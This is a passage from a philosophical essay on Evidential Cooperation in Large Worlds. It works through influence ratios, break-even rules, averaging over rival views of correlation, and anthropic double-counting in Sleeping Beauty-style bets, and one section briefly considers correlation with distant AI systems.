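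This is the difference between her total influence and her usable influence, the part she can exploit by reasoning about it. According to this argument, her usable influence extends only to agents who also take acausal influence seriously. Suppose her total influence averages 0.02 over a million agents, so that 20,000 of them follow her in expectation. If only 1% of the million reason acausally, and her influence over each of those is 0.2, her usable influence leads only 2,000 to follow her in expectation.

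The same problem affects the case for voting in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, which relies partly on members of the same demographic groups tending to vote alike. If a voter goes to the polls because EDT recommends it, her decision may be little evidence about neighbours who are responding to the candidates. According to the tickle defence, a similar argument in the literature on Newcomb's problem, an agent who already knows her own beliefs and desires learns little from her act about anything else those beliefs and desires might indicate.

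Losing influence doesn't necessarily change Alice's decision. If acausal reasoners are equally common among agents with her values and agents with other values, the influence ratio stays the same. But a large enough loss can still make defecting better, as it did in the million-agent model. If acausal reasoners are more common in one group, the ratio changes too.

Usable influence might not have this limit. EDT requires only that Alice's act change her probabilities, not that the other agent be thinking about her. If she doesn't know why the argument for ECL appeals to her, her acting on it could be evidence of a generous disposition that she shares with agents who have never heard the argument. But the better she understands her own motives, the less evidence of this kind her act can provide.

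She also has to believe that her choices stay correlated with those of other acausal reasoners when she relies on that correlation. If she and Bob were similar until she took up ECL, their earlier similarity is no longer a good guide to whether their choices are correlated. That depends on whether her current thought process, including her thoughts about the correlation, resembles Bob's.

### The same abstract choice

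Agents who reason acausally may still have very different options. Finnveden counts his influence over a civilisation as zero if it has no act analogous to his own, so the estimate depends heavily on whether acts can be analogous at a more abstract level.

Proponents of ECL think that one agent's choice can be evidence about the choices of very different agents, because they all face the same abstract choice. Each can commit to doing its best, from now on, for the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with. If many kinds of agent find this option obvious, can bind themselves to it, and are in similar positions when they consider it, then Alice's commitment is evidence that aliens make it too. The commitment has to be sincere, since a half-hearted attempt would be evidence of half-hearted attempts elsewhere.

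It is doubtful whether a person can make such a commitment. Suppose Alice makes it today, and next year she gets a chance to do something that would greatly benefit other agents' values but not her own. If she then reconsiders whether to go through with it, she will know that her choice results from that reconsideration and not from a settled policy of serving everyone's values. Her choice would then be evidence mainly about agents who face a similar concrete decision and approach it as she does, not about everyone who once considered the abstract commitment.

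She could try to bind her future self by changing what she cares about, perhaps by spending time in communities with other values. But the argument for ECL is complicated, and if she later rejected it, she might not be able to change back. An ideal agent could adopt new values that would lapse if the argument turned out to be wrong, but humans can't. And the more precisely she plans the change, the less her decision resembles any decision an alien faces.

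Agents may also disagree about what counts as not cooperating. Suppose Bob can pay $1 to give Alice $10, give her $1 at no cost to himself, or give her nothing. Alice might regard giving the free $1 as the default if he isn't cooperating, while Bob regards giving nothing as the default. They would then disagree about which of his acts matches her refusal to cooperate.

These objections show that "we all face the same choice" is an assumption about psychology as well as logic, and that it is weakest for agents who cannot bind their future selves. They don't show that influence over aliens is zero.

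### Influence over AI systems

Finnveden asks whether ECL gives people a reason to benefit distant AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended. It does so only if human choices are evidence about what those systems choose. He thinks our choices are less likely to be evidence about these systems' choices than about those of evolved aliens, partly because the systems' minds probably differ more from ours.

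He gives an argument on each side of a related question, how far a person's choice is evidence about the choices of humans with different values, and says that similar considerations apply to AI. The first argument is that the case for ECL is much the same whatever one's values are, so a person who acts on it gets evidence about anyone else who considers it. The second is that most of what she knows about how readily agents act on such arguments comes from watching other people, so her own decision adds little, though it may be good evidence about the few agents who are especially like her.

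The second argument can make a large numerical difference. Suppose Alice has watched 1,000 people decide whether to cooperate, and half of them did. She considers it equally likely that agents who think almost exactly as she does cooperate at this general rate or at a separate rate she knows nothing about. Her influence over one of these agents is then about 17%, more than 300 times her influence over anyone else, which is about 0.05%. If distant AI systems belong with everyone else, she has very little influence over each of them. The influence ratio also depends heavily on whether agents who share her values belong in the closer group.

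Finnveden also expects future actors to know much more than we do about which values exist elsewhere. An advanced AI system with this knowledge would not share the ignorance of a person choosing today, which is another reason to doubt that their choices are correlated. It might also be able to bind itself to a policy in a way humans can't.

He does not think concern for distant AI systems significantly reduces the value of work on alignment, which tries to give AI the goals its makers intend. That concern might make it worthwhile to build AI that would still have other desirable inclinations if its goals went wrong. But he finds it very hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm.

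### When agents disagree about the correlation

Two people can agree about everything they have observed and still disagree about their influence. Suppose Carol and Dan each regard their own choice as a draw from the same pool as the aliens' choices, but Carol's prior for the share of aliens who cooperate is Beta(1, 1) and Dan's is Beta(50, 50). Both expect half the aliens to cooperate, but Carol's influence over each alien is 33%, while Dan's is 1%. Both figures would fall to about 0.1% if they could watch 1,000 aliens choose, but they can't, so no observation forces them to agree.

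The disagreement could persist even between agents with full information about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs with access to each other's code, but each is too complex for the other to work out what it will do. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure and concludes that they will probably give the same output. There is a mathematical fact about what each program outputs, but it is much less clear that there is a fact about what Bob's program would output if Alice's gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

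The question resembles asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if some digit of π were different. No calculation can answer it, because a different digit would contradict the mathematics used in the calculation. Reasoners have to rely on rules of thumb learned from mathematics they can check. Two reasoners could predict real mathematical results equally well and still disagree about what would follow from something that never happens.

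Disagreement about how one side would respond can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose Alice considers making a binding promise to cooperate but decides against it because she predicts that Bob would respond badly. Bob would have predicted that he would respond by cooperating. Because Alice never makes the promise, neither of them gets any evidence of a mistake, and the same thing can happen again.

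Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. An EDT agent pays if she thinks her influence over the other player is above one third. If Alice puts her influence over Bob at 0.5 and Bob puts his over her at 0.1, she pays and he doesn't, so she loses $1 and he gains $3. If she had known his estimate and his decision theory, she would have expected him to keep his dollar whatever she did, and her influence over him would have been zero. A disagreement about the strength of a correlation can therefore weaken the correlation itself. To estimate her influence over distant agents, Alice has to consider how similar their priors are to hers, as well as their decision procedures.

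One remedy for agents in contact with one another is to talk, although even this requires some agreement about correlations. If Alice says that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut", he still has to judge how her program would behave if he said it. Humans manage this well because they have similar brains and a long history of learning to coordinate. Another remedy is to cooperate at random occasionally and see what happens, though this sometimes means agents act against their better judgement, and it could disrupt cooperation that already works. Neither remedy is available in ECL, where distant agents cannot exchange messages or observe the results of each other's choices.

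Distant agents might independently arrive at similar estimates. Some beliefs about correlation, such as the belief that a near-copy will do what one does, are so well supported that any capable reasoner will probably hold them. For harder cases, advanced reasoners might also converge on the same rules of thumb, because those rules work best on mathematical problems whose answers they can check. But as agents become more complex, the number of possible interactions between them may grow much faster than the evidence about any one of them. Estimates of one's influence are therefore likely to be less arbitrary for near-copies than for aliens or advanced AI systems.

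## Judging whether influence is stronger over agents who share one's values

In a large population, what Alice should do depends mostly on the ratio of her influence over agents who share her values to her influence over the rest, however uncertain her estimates of each are. In Chi and Aldred's million-agent model, she should stop cooperating if this ratio is above about 3.06. Some proponents of ECL think the true ratio is close to 1, while some critics think it is so high that ECL should hardly change what anyone does.

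The break-even rule can be restated as a question about a sample. Suppose every other agent is either linked with Alice, meaning that it makes the same choice as she does, or completely independent of her. Her influence over a group is then the chance that a random member is linked with her. Let q be the share of linked agents who have her values. As before, f is the share of all agents who have them, and m is the multiplier. In a large population, the break-even rule then simplifies, and Alice should cooperate when

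q < m f

In other words, for cooperating to be the better choice, her values must be less than m times as common among the agents linked with her as among agents in general. If m is 3 and f is 1%, q must be below 3%. In the million-agent model, about 20 of the 1,010 agents who follow her choice, or 2%, share her values, so she should cooperate. If the linked agents were a random sample of all agents, q would equal f, the influence ratio would be 1, and any multiplier above 1 would favour cooperating.

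### The case for a ratio near 1

FRI's argument for ECL assumes that agents' values do not strongly constrain how they make decisions. If so, some agents with values very different from Alice's should reason about decision problems as she does and reach the same conclusions.

One reason to believe this is that people with different values often agree about decision theory. Oesterheld suggests that sharing a decision theory may be enough for a substantial correlation, though he generally prefers to argue from similar decision procedures rather than from shared rationality, which he considers less rigorous.

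Alice probably shouldn't pay in the dollar game against a stranger just because the stranger accepts EDT. EDT relies on estimates of influence that it doesn't supply, so they could both apply it correctly and still choose differently. A shared decision theory makes a link between their choices more likely, but how much more likely depends on everything else that goes into those choices.

Agents with different values might also converge on the same reasoning because it is correct, just as capable mathematicians anywhere would find the same prime numbers. If there is a correct answer to whether one should cooperate with distant agents, advanced civilisations might all find it. Their convergence would link them with one another, but it would link them with Alice only to the extent that she is good at finding the answer herself. Human philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so her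 answer may be unreliable. If it is barely more reliable than a coin toss, it is very weak evidence about theirs.

Agents might instead converge on ways of thinking that succeed, because those tend to spread. This works best for reasoning whose benefits appear nearby. A civilisation that practises ECL makes sacrifices at home and never observes the benefit, so natural selection and imitation would not directly favour ECL. They could still favour general habits of reasoning that happen to lead to it.

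Very different agents may face the same abstract choice, which is another reason to expect a low ratio. Finnveden describes an algorithm for choosing a cooperative policy, which recommends that an agent change its behaviour only if it can expect the change to benefit its own values. The reasons for following this algorithm are much the same in any situation.

But agents' values still affect what they do when they follow the algorithm. An agent with very rare values may gain nothing from cooperating, so following the algorithm would mean carrying on as before. This depends on how common the agent's values are and how much others can do to further them, not on what the values are. An art-lover and someone who wants to reduce suffering could be in the same position.

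### How fragile the links are

Two agents may need more than a shared decision theory for their decisions to be linked. They may also need to form beliefs in similar ways, so that the same evidence leads them to the same view of whether they are linked. And they need to have received compatible evidence.

Humans find these conditions hard to meet. How much an argument persuades Alice may depend on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who presents it. When she has plenty of energy, she might work out the conditions for a link with Bob, look for signs that they both meet them, and calculate whether to cooperate. When she is tired, she might assume there is almost certainly no link, decide it isn't worth checking, and defect. If she can't rely on a link between her own decisions on different days, she has little reason to expect one between her decisions and an alien's.

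The conditions may be stricter than necessary, because two agents can make the same choice without holding the same beliefs. In the dollar game, an EDT agent who estimates its influence at 0.4 and one who estimates it at 0.9 both pay, because both estimates are above one third. Small differences in mood or wording matter only if they move an agent's estimate across that threshold.

A link also doesn't have to be certain. An appendix to the forum post *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how the payoffs determine the minimum chance of a link that Alice needs to justify cooperating. Suppose she and Bob get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. This is the dollar game with 1 added to every payoff, so the threshold is again one third.

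If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the threshold depends on how likely Bob is to cooperate when there is no link. It rises from one third, if he would certainly defect, to one half, if he would certainly cooperate. This is because Bob's cooperation is worth 3 to Alice whatever she does in the first game, but in the second it is worth 3 if she cooperates and 4 if she defects. So when contributions don't simply add up, Alice has to estimate how likely each group is to cooperate without a link, as well as the influence ratio.

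Fragility changes the influence ratio only if agents with Alice's values are more likely than others to match her on the details that can break a link.

Suppose a link requires a match on several independent details, and agents with Alice's values have a 90% chance of matching her on each. The table shows what happens if other agents have the same chance or a slightly lower one.

| Details that must match | Other agents' chance of matching each | Influence over agents with her values | Influence over other agents | Influence ratio |
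|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10.5 |

If the chances are equal, the ratio stays at 1 however fragile the links are. But a difference of ten percentage points, which hardly matters when there are three details, is enough to rule out cooperation when there are ten. So fragility alone doesn't count against ECL, but it magnifies any tendency of like-minded agents to share values. Mood probably doesn't affect the ratio, since an alien with Alice's values is no more likely than any other alien to share her mood.

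DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks this doubt probably extends to advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. As the table shows, the difference can be large even if values only slightly affect each step of the reasoning, as long as there are many steps.

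### Common origin

A more specific argument for a high ratio is that when two agents' decisions are linked, it is usually because the agents have similar genes, brains or experiences, which also shape their values. If so, most of the agents linked with Alice will have values close to hers and will not be a typical sample of cooperators across the universe.

Suppose that after lunch, Alice plays one prisoner's dilemma against her pre-lunch self and another against a randomly chosen alien who accepts ECL but whose origins have nothing in common with hers. Her decision is surely more likely to be linked to her earlier self's than to the alien's. Similarly, animals that look and behave alike usually share an ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but less often, and unrelated minds may reach the same decision in the same way even less often.

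The lunch example shows that an agent with Alice's origins is more likely to be linked with her than a stranger is. Most of the agents linked with her could still be strangers if strangers sufficiently outnumber those who share her origins, even if any given stranger is very unlikely to be linked with her.

Suppose there are a trillion agents, 1% of whom share Alice's values. Her influence over a typical agent is one in a million, regardless of that agent's values, so she has a million linked strangers. She also has some near-copies, who all share her values, and her influence over each is 0.5.

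| Near-copies | Linked near-copies | Share of linked agents with her values | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.1% | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5.7% | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 34% | 51 |

Each near-copy is 500,000 times as likely as a stranger to be linked with her, but with a thousand near-copies the ratio is still almost 1. With 100,000, the ratio is 6 and she should defect, although about 95% of her links are still with strangers. So critics don't need to show that most links come from a common origin. With a multiplier of 3, defecting becomes better at about 41,000 near-copies, or one for every 24 million agents.

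This makes the frequency of near-copies important, and a larger universe does not necessarily change it. If the universe doubles in size without becoming more varied, Alice can expect twice as many near-copies and twice as many strangers. The many-worlds interpretation does not necessarily favour near-copies either. It gives Alice a great many of them in branches that split from hers recently, but each of those branches also contains everyone else in her universe.

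### Whether a common origin fixes values

Near-copies are an extreme case, because they share Alice's values almost by definition. Agents with a looser common origin can disagree much more. All humans have similar brains and share an evolutionary history, and many grow up in the same culture, but they still disagree about how much animals, art, freedom or future generations matter. If common origin links Alice with other humans and human-like aliens, many of the agents linked with her will have different values from hers.

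These agents' values could still be very unlike those of agents in general. Suppose everyone linked with Alice comes from a human-like species, and 10% of agents in such species share her values, but only 1% of all agents do. The influence ratio is then 11, so she should not cooperate by spreading help over everyone's values. Most of the help from her and the agents linked with her would go to values that none of them hold.

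If she and the agents linked with her instead help only the values found in human-like species, the relevant population is smaller, and her values make up 10% of it. Her influence is the same over all its members, so the influence ratio is 1. With a multiplier of 3, the break-even ratio is 3.86, so cooperating is clearly better. The belief about common origin is therefore a reason to cooperate with this narrower group rather than with everyone.

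When cooperation is limited to a narrower group of similar creatures in similar environments, there are fewer differences to exploit, so the multiplier may be well below 3. The linked agents also have to agree on who belongs to the group. If Alice helps human-like species while agents like her elsewhere help all mammals, or all evolved life, some of the help will go to creatures outside the intended group.

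Origin may also correlate more strongly with some values than with others. Suppose the taste for abstract argument that led Alice to ECL also led her to care about suffering in distant places. Agents who reason like her will then often share that concern. But if she also loves the landscape where she grew up, agents who reason like her have no particular reason to love it too.

### Whether linked agents with other values are typical

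Suppose many of the agents linked with Alice share her values, but she is confident that plenty don't. To help those who don't, she needs to know what they want. Oesterheld argues that we can get at least weak evidence about what superrational cooperators elsewhere value. This evidence is useful to Alice if the linked agents who don't share her values are typical of such cooperators.

An agent whose values differ from Alice's may have only a few ways to arrive at the same decision as Alice. It would be surprising if every set of values were equally likely to lead to that decision.

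Suppose there are 100 equally common sets of values, and the agents linked with Alice are divided equally among five of them, including her own. Each of the five is then 20 times as common among linked agents as among agents in general. Suppose also that each dollar an agent gives up produces $3 worth of value for the recipients. If the linked agents all spread their help evenly over the 100 sets of values, only 15 cents' worth of value per dollar given up goes to anything that any of them care about, so all five groups lose. The linked agents would need to hold at least 34 of the 100 sets of values for them all to gain.

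If they could identify the five, they could help only those, and every group would gain. So Alice's ignorance does more harm than the narrow range of values among the linked agents. That narrow range is a problem only if the agents don't know which values it includes.

Alice could try to work this out by considering how an agent might come to be linked with her and what it would probably value in each case. But if links depend on moods and chance conversations, accurate predictions might require extremely detailed simulations of other minds, which could use more resources than cooperation would gain. The results would also apply only to agents linked with Alice, so nobody else could rely on them. Rough guesses take less effort, but there are many more ways to help the wrong values than the right ones. So some critics think Alice should act as though she had never heard of ECL unless she finds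 good evidence about the values of linked agents.

The objection is strongest against help designed for one set of values. If Alice protects something that agents in almost any of the 100 groups would want, such as a civilisation's ability to reflect on its own values and cooperate with others, it matters much less which five groups are linked with her. But it is hard to find acts that are both this broadly useful and different from what she would have done anyway.

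### Assigning a ratio

Alice can use these considerations to make a rough estimate by listing the factors her choice depends on. For each factor, she estimates how many times more likely an agent with her values is to match her than an agent with other values, assuming the agent already matches her on the factors earlier in the list. She then multiplies these ratios. She leaves near-copies aside for now. The figures in this table are only illustrative.

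| What her choice depends on | Does it also shape values? | Ratio | What would change her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting EDT or a similar theory | A little, through education and culture | 1.2 | A survey of whether people with her values favour EDT unusually often |
| Knowing the argument for ECL | A little, because people hear of it from others with similar concerns | 1.2 | Evidence that people with very different concerns come up with it independently |
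| How she judges whether two decisions are linked | Perhaps a lot, if both come from the same upbringing or type of brain | 2 | Evidence that reasoners with very different backgrounds use the same rules |
| Her mood and how someone phrased the question | Hardly at all | 1 | Very little, since it affects both groups equally |

The product is 2.88, slightly below the break-even ratio of 3.06. She then includes her near-copies, which add 0.5 if there are 10,000 of them among a trillion agents and her other influences are unchanged. This raises the ratio to 3.38, so defecting becomes better.

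Changing either of two guesses could easily reverse this result. If near-copies were ten times rarer, they would add only 0.05, and the total would be 2.93. If she lowered the ratio for how she judges links from 2 to 1.5, the total would be about 2.7, even with all 10,000 near-copies. In either case she should cooperate.

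## Averaging over rival estimates of influence

If Alice accepts EDT, she can average over different sets of guesses about her influence instead of settling on one. She can treat uncertainty about the strength of a correlation like uncertainty about the weather, weighting each possibility by its probability.

This works because, to apply EDT, Alice needs to know only how likely Bob is to cooperate given each of her acts. A probability of 30% affects her decision in the same way whether it comes from one confident account of how Bob thinks or from a mixture of several accounts she partly believes.

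### Influence as an average over views

A view of influence is a candidate account of how strong Alice's influence is over each group. Let P(v) be her credence in view v, and d_v(B|A) her influence over Bob if v is true. Her probability that Bob cooperates if she does is

P(B|A) = Σ P(v|A) × P(B|A, v)

The sum runs over all the views, and P(v|A) is her credence in v given that she cooperates. Subtracting the same expression for not cooperating gives her influence:

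d(B|A) = Σ [P(v|A) × P(B|A, v) − P(v|not A) × P(B|not A, v)]

If her act is no evidence about which view is true, P(v|A) and P(v|not A) both equal P(v), and the formula reduces to

d(B|A) = Σ P(v) × d_v(B|A)

Her influence is then the average of the influence she would have under each view, weighted by her credence in that view. This is why even odds on total influence and no influence came to 0.5 in Finnveden's example. If she later learns which is true, her estimate will move to 1 or 0, but she can't predict which. Finnveden contrasts this kind of evidence with evidence that predictably leaves an agent with very little influence.

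Her views have to meet the condition that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets for the states in an EDT table, so Alice can't simply average over them if cooperating makes one of them more likely. She then needs a second sum:

d(B|A) = Σ P(v|A) × d_v(B|A) + Σ [P(v|A) − P(v|not A)] × P(B|not A, v)

The second sum is positive if her cooperating is evidence for views on which Bob was likely to cooperate anyway. Suppose she has no influence over Bob on either of two views, but he is 80% likely to cooperate on the first and 20% likely on the second. Her credence in the first view is 60% if she cooperates and 40% if she doesn't. Her overall probability that Bob cooperates is then 56% if she cooperates and 44% if she doesn't, so her influence is 0.12, even though it is zero on both views.

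The earlier calculation that treated Alice's choice as a random draw from a group works entirely in this way. Each possible share of cooperators is a separate view, and under each one she has no influence over Bob. All her influence comes from the evidence her choice gives about which share is correct.

Even a slight effect of this kind can matter in a large population. If cooperating raises her credence in the more optimistic view by two percentage points, and strangers' cooperation rates differ by 40 points between the views, the second sum adds 0.008 to her influence over each stranger. This is eight times her influence over strangers in the million-agent model.

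The tickle defence gives her some reason to expect no such effect if she already knows how she will act on her credences. But people often don't know what they will do until they do it, and she may learn something about how readily an argument persuades others to act when she finds that it persuaded her. If she includes the second sum, she has to check that the views' own estimates of influence don't already include it.

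### Two cases in the million-agent model

Suppose Alice faces the choice in the million-agent model and is considering three views of her influence. The broad view uses the model's original influences, and all the other figures are invented for illustration.

- On the broad view, values have little to do with how agents decide, so her influence reaches many kinds of agent.
- On the fragile view, links break so easily that she influences only a handful of agents almost identical to her.
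- On the value-bound view, she has ten times as much influence over agents who share her values as on the broad view, and the same influence over strangers.

| View | Influence over agents with her values | Influence over others | Defect | Cooperate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 | Cooperate, by $9.33 |
| Fragile | 0.00002 | 0 | $1.20 | $0.04 | Defect, by $1.16 |
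| Value-bound | 0.02 | 0.001 | $200.98 | $35.73 | Defect, by $165.25 |

Suppose she has 20% credence in the broad view and 80% in the fragile view. Her average influence is 0.000416 over agents with her values and 0.0002 over strangers. Cooperating is worth about $6.10 and defecting about $5.16, so she should cooperate, even though she thinks the view that favours cooperating is probably false. By her credences, there is an 80% chance that cooperating is worth $1.16 less than defecting and a 20% chance that it is worth $9.33 more. She should cooperate if her credence in the broad view is above about 11%.

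Now suppose she has 90% credence in the broad view and 10% in the value-bound view. Her average influence is 0.0038 over agents with her values and 0.001 over strangers. Defecting is worth about $39.00 and cooperating about $30.87, so she should defect, even though she is 90% confident in a view that favours cooperating. Defecting is better whenever her credence in the value-bound view is above about 5.3%.

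In both cases the less likely view determines what she should do, because more is at stake if it is true. If she acted only on the more likely view, she would choose wrongly both times.

It is also risky to leave a view out because it seems far-fetched. In the mixture of 20% broad and 80% fragile, moving one percentage point from the fragile view to the value-bound view makes defecting worth about $7.16 and cooperating about $6.45, which reverses the decision. A credence of 0.6% in the value-bound view would have been enough. Alice therefore also has to ask whether her influence would be much larger on some view she finds implausible.

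### Averages that mislead

The earlier estimates gave the ratio between Alice's influence over like-minded agents and her influence over strangers. Averaging the ratios that different views imply gives the wrong answer, because a ratio leaves out how large the influences are, and therefore how much is at stake.

The problem is clearest with the fragile view, on which she has no influence over strangers and the ratio is therefore infinite. Any credence in that view would make the average ratio infinite and rule out cooperation, even though little is at stake if it is true.

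She could avoid infinity by turning the ratio upside down, so that it measures her influence over strangers as a share of her influence over her own side. She could then average these shares and convert the result back. But this gives different answers again:

| Method | 20% broad, 80% fragile | 90% broad, 10% value-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average the influences, then take their ratio | 2.08 | 3.8 |
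| Average the ratios | infinite | 3.8 |
| Average the upside-down ratios, then convert back | 10 | 2.2 |
| Correct choice | cooperate | defect |

The break-even ratio is about 3.06. In the last column, averaging the ratios gives the right choice only because the broad and value-bound views happen to give the same estimate of her influence over strangers. Averaging the reciprocals of the ratios gives the wrong choice in both columns.

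If Alice is unsure which of two estimates of the ratio is right, she has to consider what each implies about the influences themselves. The ratio might be higher because like-minded agents reason almost identically to her, which increases her influence over them. It might be just as high because strangers are completely unlike her, which reduces her influence over strangers. Both explanations make cooperation look worse, but only the first also raises the stakes, because it increases her influence.

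Averaging influences is a shortcut that works here because the value of each option rises in proportion to the influences. If returns diminish, so that the thousandth cooperator helps less than the first, Alice should instead work out what each option is worth on each view and average those values. For example, with 20% credence in the broad view and 80% in the fragile one, her average influence over 990,000 strangers is 0.0002, so she expects 198 to follow her. But she actually has a one-in-five chance of about 990 followers and a four-in-five chance of none. This difference matters if 990 cooperators are not five times as good as 198.

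She also has to keep quantities together if they depend on each other. Suppose she is unsure who counts as relevantly similar to her. On a strict standard, 1,000 distant art-lovers count, and her influence over each is 0.2. On a loose standard, 100,000 count, and her influence over each is 0.0002. She thinks the two standards are equally likely to be right.

In expectation, 200 art-lovers follow her on the strict standard and 20 on the loose one, for an average of 110. If each does good that she values at $0.01, their help is worth $1.10, which barely covers the dollar that cooperating costs her. But if she averages the number of art-lovers and her influence separately, she gets 50,500 agents and an influence of 0.1001. Multiplying these gives about 5,055 expected followers, whose help is worth more than $50.

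This mistake is easy to make because the estimates often come from different sources. Someone thinking about all the civilisations in the universe might estimate the number of agents, while someone thinking about near-copies estimates the influence. Alice should multiply influence, number of agents and gains from cooperation within each view, then average the results across views.

### Why worlds with many agents weigh more

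The number of agents affects the stakes in the same way as the strength of influence does. Suppose Alice accepts the broad view but doesn't know whether there are a million agents or 10,000, with 1% sharing her values either way. Cooperating is better by $9.33 in the larger world, while defecting is better by $0.87 in the smaller one, where it is worth $1.20 and cooperating is worth $0.33. She should cooperate if her credence in the larger world is above about 8.5%.

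If the larger world had 100 million agents, a credence of less than 0.1% would be enough.

Her decision also depends on what credence she should start with. Some philosophers think that her own existence is evidence for a populous world, because someone like her is more likely to exist in a world with more observers. If they are right, she should raise her credence in the million-agent world before she does the calculation. Proponents of ECL who mention this argument warn that it is controversial and combines badly with EDT.

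### Counting the same agents twice

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers say the probability of heads is one half, because Sleeping Beauty always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say it is one third, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. Philosophers who apply thirder reasoning to cosmology multiply their credence in each possible world by the number of observers it contains, a rule called the self-indication assumption.

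Suppose that, on Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $16 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she can take another bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She knows she will make the same choice at every waking.

If she is a thirder and accepts EDT, she takes both bets. The Sunday bet is worth $0.50 to her. On waking, she gives tails a probability of two thirds, and her accepting is evidence that she accepts on the other day too, so she expects to win $12 if the coin landed tails. She values the bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $20 = $1.33. But overall she loses $4 if the coin lands heads and $3 if it lands tails, so the bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

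She mistakenly counts the second waking twice, first by raising her probability of tails from one half to two thirds, and again by doubling what she expects to win on tails. A halfer who accepts EDT counts it only in the winnings, so she values the waking bet at −$4 and refuses it. A thirder who accepts CDT counts it only in the probability, so she values the bet at −$2.67 and also refuses. A halfer who accepts CDT never counts it, and other bets can guarantee her a loss.

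Alice can make the same mistake about the size of the universe. Suppose a crowded universe would contain 1,000 agents with her values in exactly her position, and a sparse one would contain 10. All of them will choose as she does. Each agent who cooperates gains $1 for their shared cause in the crowded universe and loses $1 in the sparse one. Without treating her own existence as evidence, Alice gives the crowded universe a probability of 0.5%.

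Her expected gain from cooperating is 0.005 × $1,000 = $5, and her expected loss is 0.995 × $10 = $9.95, so she should defect. But if she first treats her existence as evidence, her credence in the crowded universe rises to about 33%. If she then counts all 1,000 agents as well, she counts the hundredfold difference in population twice, and cooperating seems to gain her more than $300.

### Other evidence that can count twice

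Evidence other than existence can also cause this problem. Suppose Alice thinks a mathematical claim is as likely to be true as false, and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "true". Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $500 if it is false. At 99% confidence, she should clearly refuse.

Now suppose many copies of her have made the same check with equally reliable calculators, and she cares about their total winnings. If the claim is true, 99% of them have seen "true" and will choose as she does, compared with 1% if it is false. If she updates to 99% and then counts these copies, she acts as though the odds were 9,801 to 1 and accepts. But before anyone used a calculator, all the copies would have agreed to refuse.

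She can avoid this by keeping her original credence of 50% and using the evidence only to determine how many copies share her position. She then gets odds of 99 to 1 and refuses the bet. If there is only one Alice, this method gives the same result as ordinary updating, so it doesn't change everyday decisions. Some people reject the correction because they think the extra winners justify the more generous odds, but they would then have to accept a bet that every copy would have wanted to rule out beforehand.

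The same thing could happen when Alice weighs the arguments for ECL. Suppose 10% of agents would find those arguments persuasive if the broad view were true, and only 1% if the fragile view were true. Alice finds them persuasive, and she might take this as 10 to 1 evidence for the broad view, then also count ten times as many persuaded agents on that view. This would multiply the broad view's relative weight by a hundred, when her being persuaded justifies only a factor of ten.

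Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that EDT agents fall for a Dutch book in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem whether they are halfers or thirders. Some people conclude that EDT agents should not update on observations before they calculate expected value, and should use observations only to work out which agents are in their position.

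### Deciding without a credence about where one is

Armstrong (2017) takes a similar approach in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He uses the probability an outside observer would give each world, assumes that identical agents choose alike, and asks how much they care about one another. He doesn't ask how confident Beauty should be when she wakes.

Suppose at each waking Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about total winnings, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x pounds, so she should pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average winnings of the people she wakes up as, the second coupon doesn't change the average, so she should pay at most 50p. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second, even though the probability of tails is one half in both.

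Armstrong applies this to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher", who takes his own existence as such strong evidence for a populous universe that he bets against strong experimental evidence. Suppose a small universe would contain one such philosopher and a large one a trillion trillion, and physics makes the two equally likely. A philosopher who cares about everyone's winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one that the universe is large, because if he is right, all the others win too, whereas a selfish one should accept only even odds.

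ECL appeals only to people who care what happens far away, so Alice is like the philosopher who cares about everyone's winnings. She should therefore act as though populous worlds were more likely, without believing that they are.

Armstrong's results also qualify the claim that this extra weight disappears for someone who cares about average welfare. If Beauty cares about the average over a group that includes ten other people besides her wakings, his formula puts the most she should pay at about 65p, and this price approaches 67p as the group grows. An average utilitarian has no reason to give extra weight to a universe with twice as many agents linked to her if it also has twice as many people in total. But if the total population stays roughly the same, she should weigh that universe almost as a total utilitarian would.

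These results are most secure for identical agents, who are certain to choose alike. Armstrong extends his theory to agents who differ, if they can adopt a link between their decisions that becomes true because they all rely on it. He leaves aside links that are only probable, which are the kind Alice has with almost everyone in ECL.

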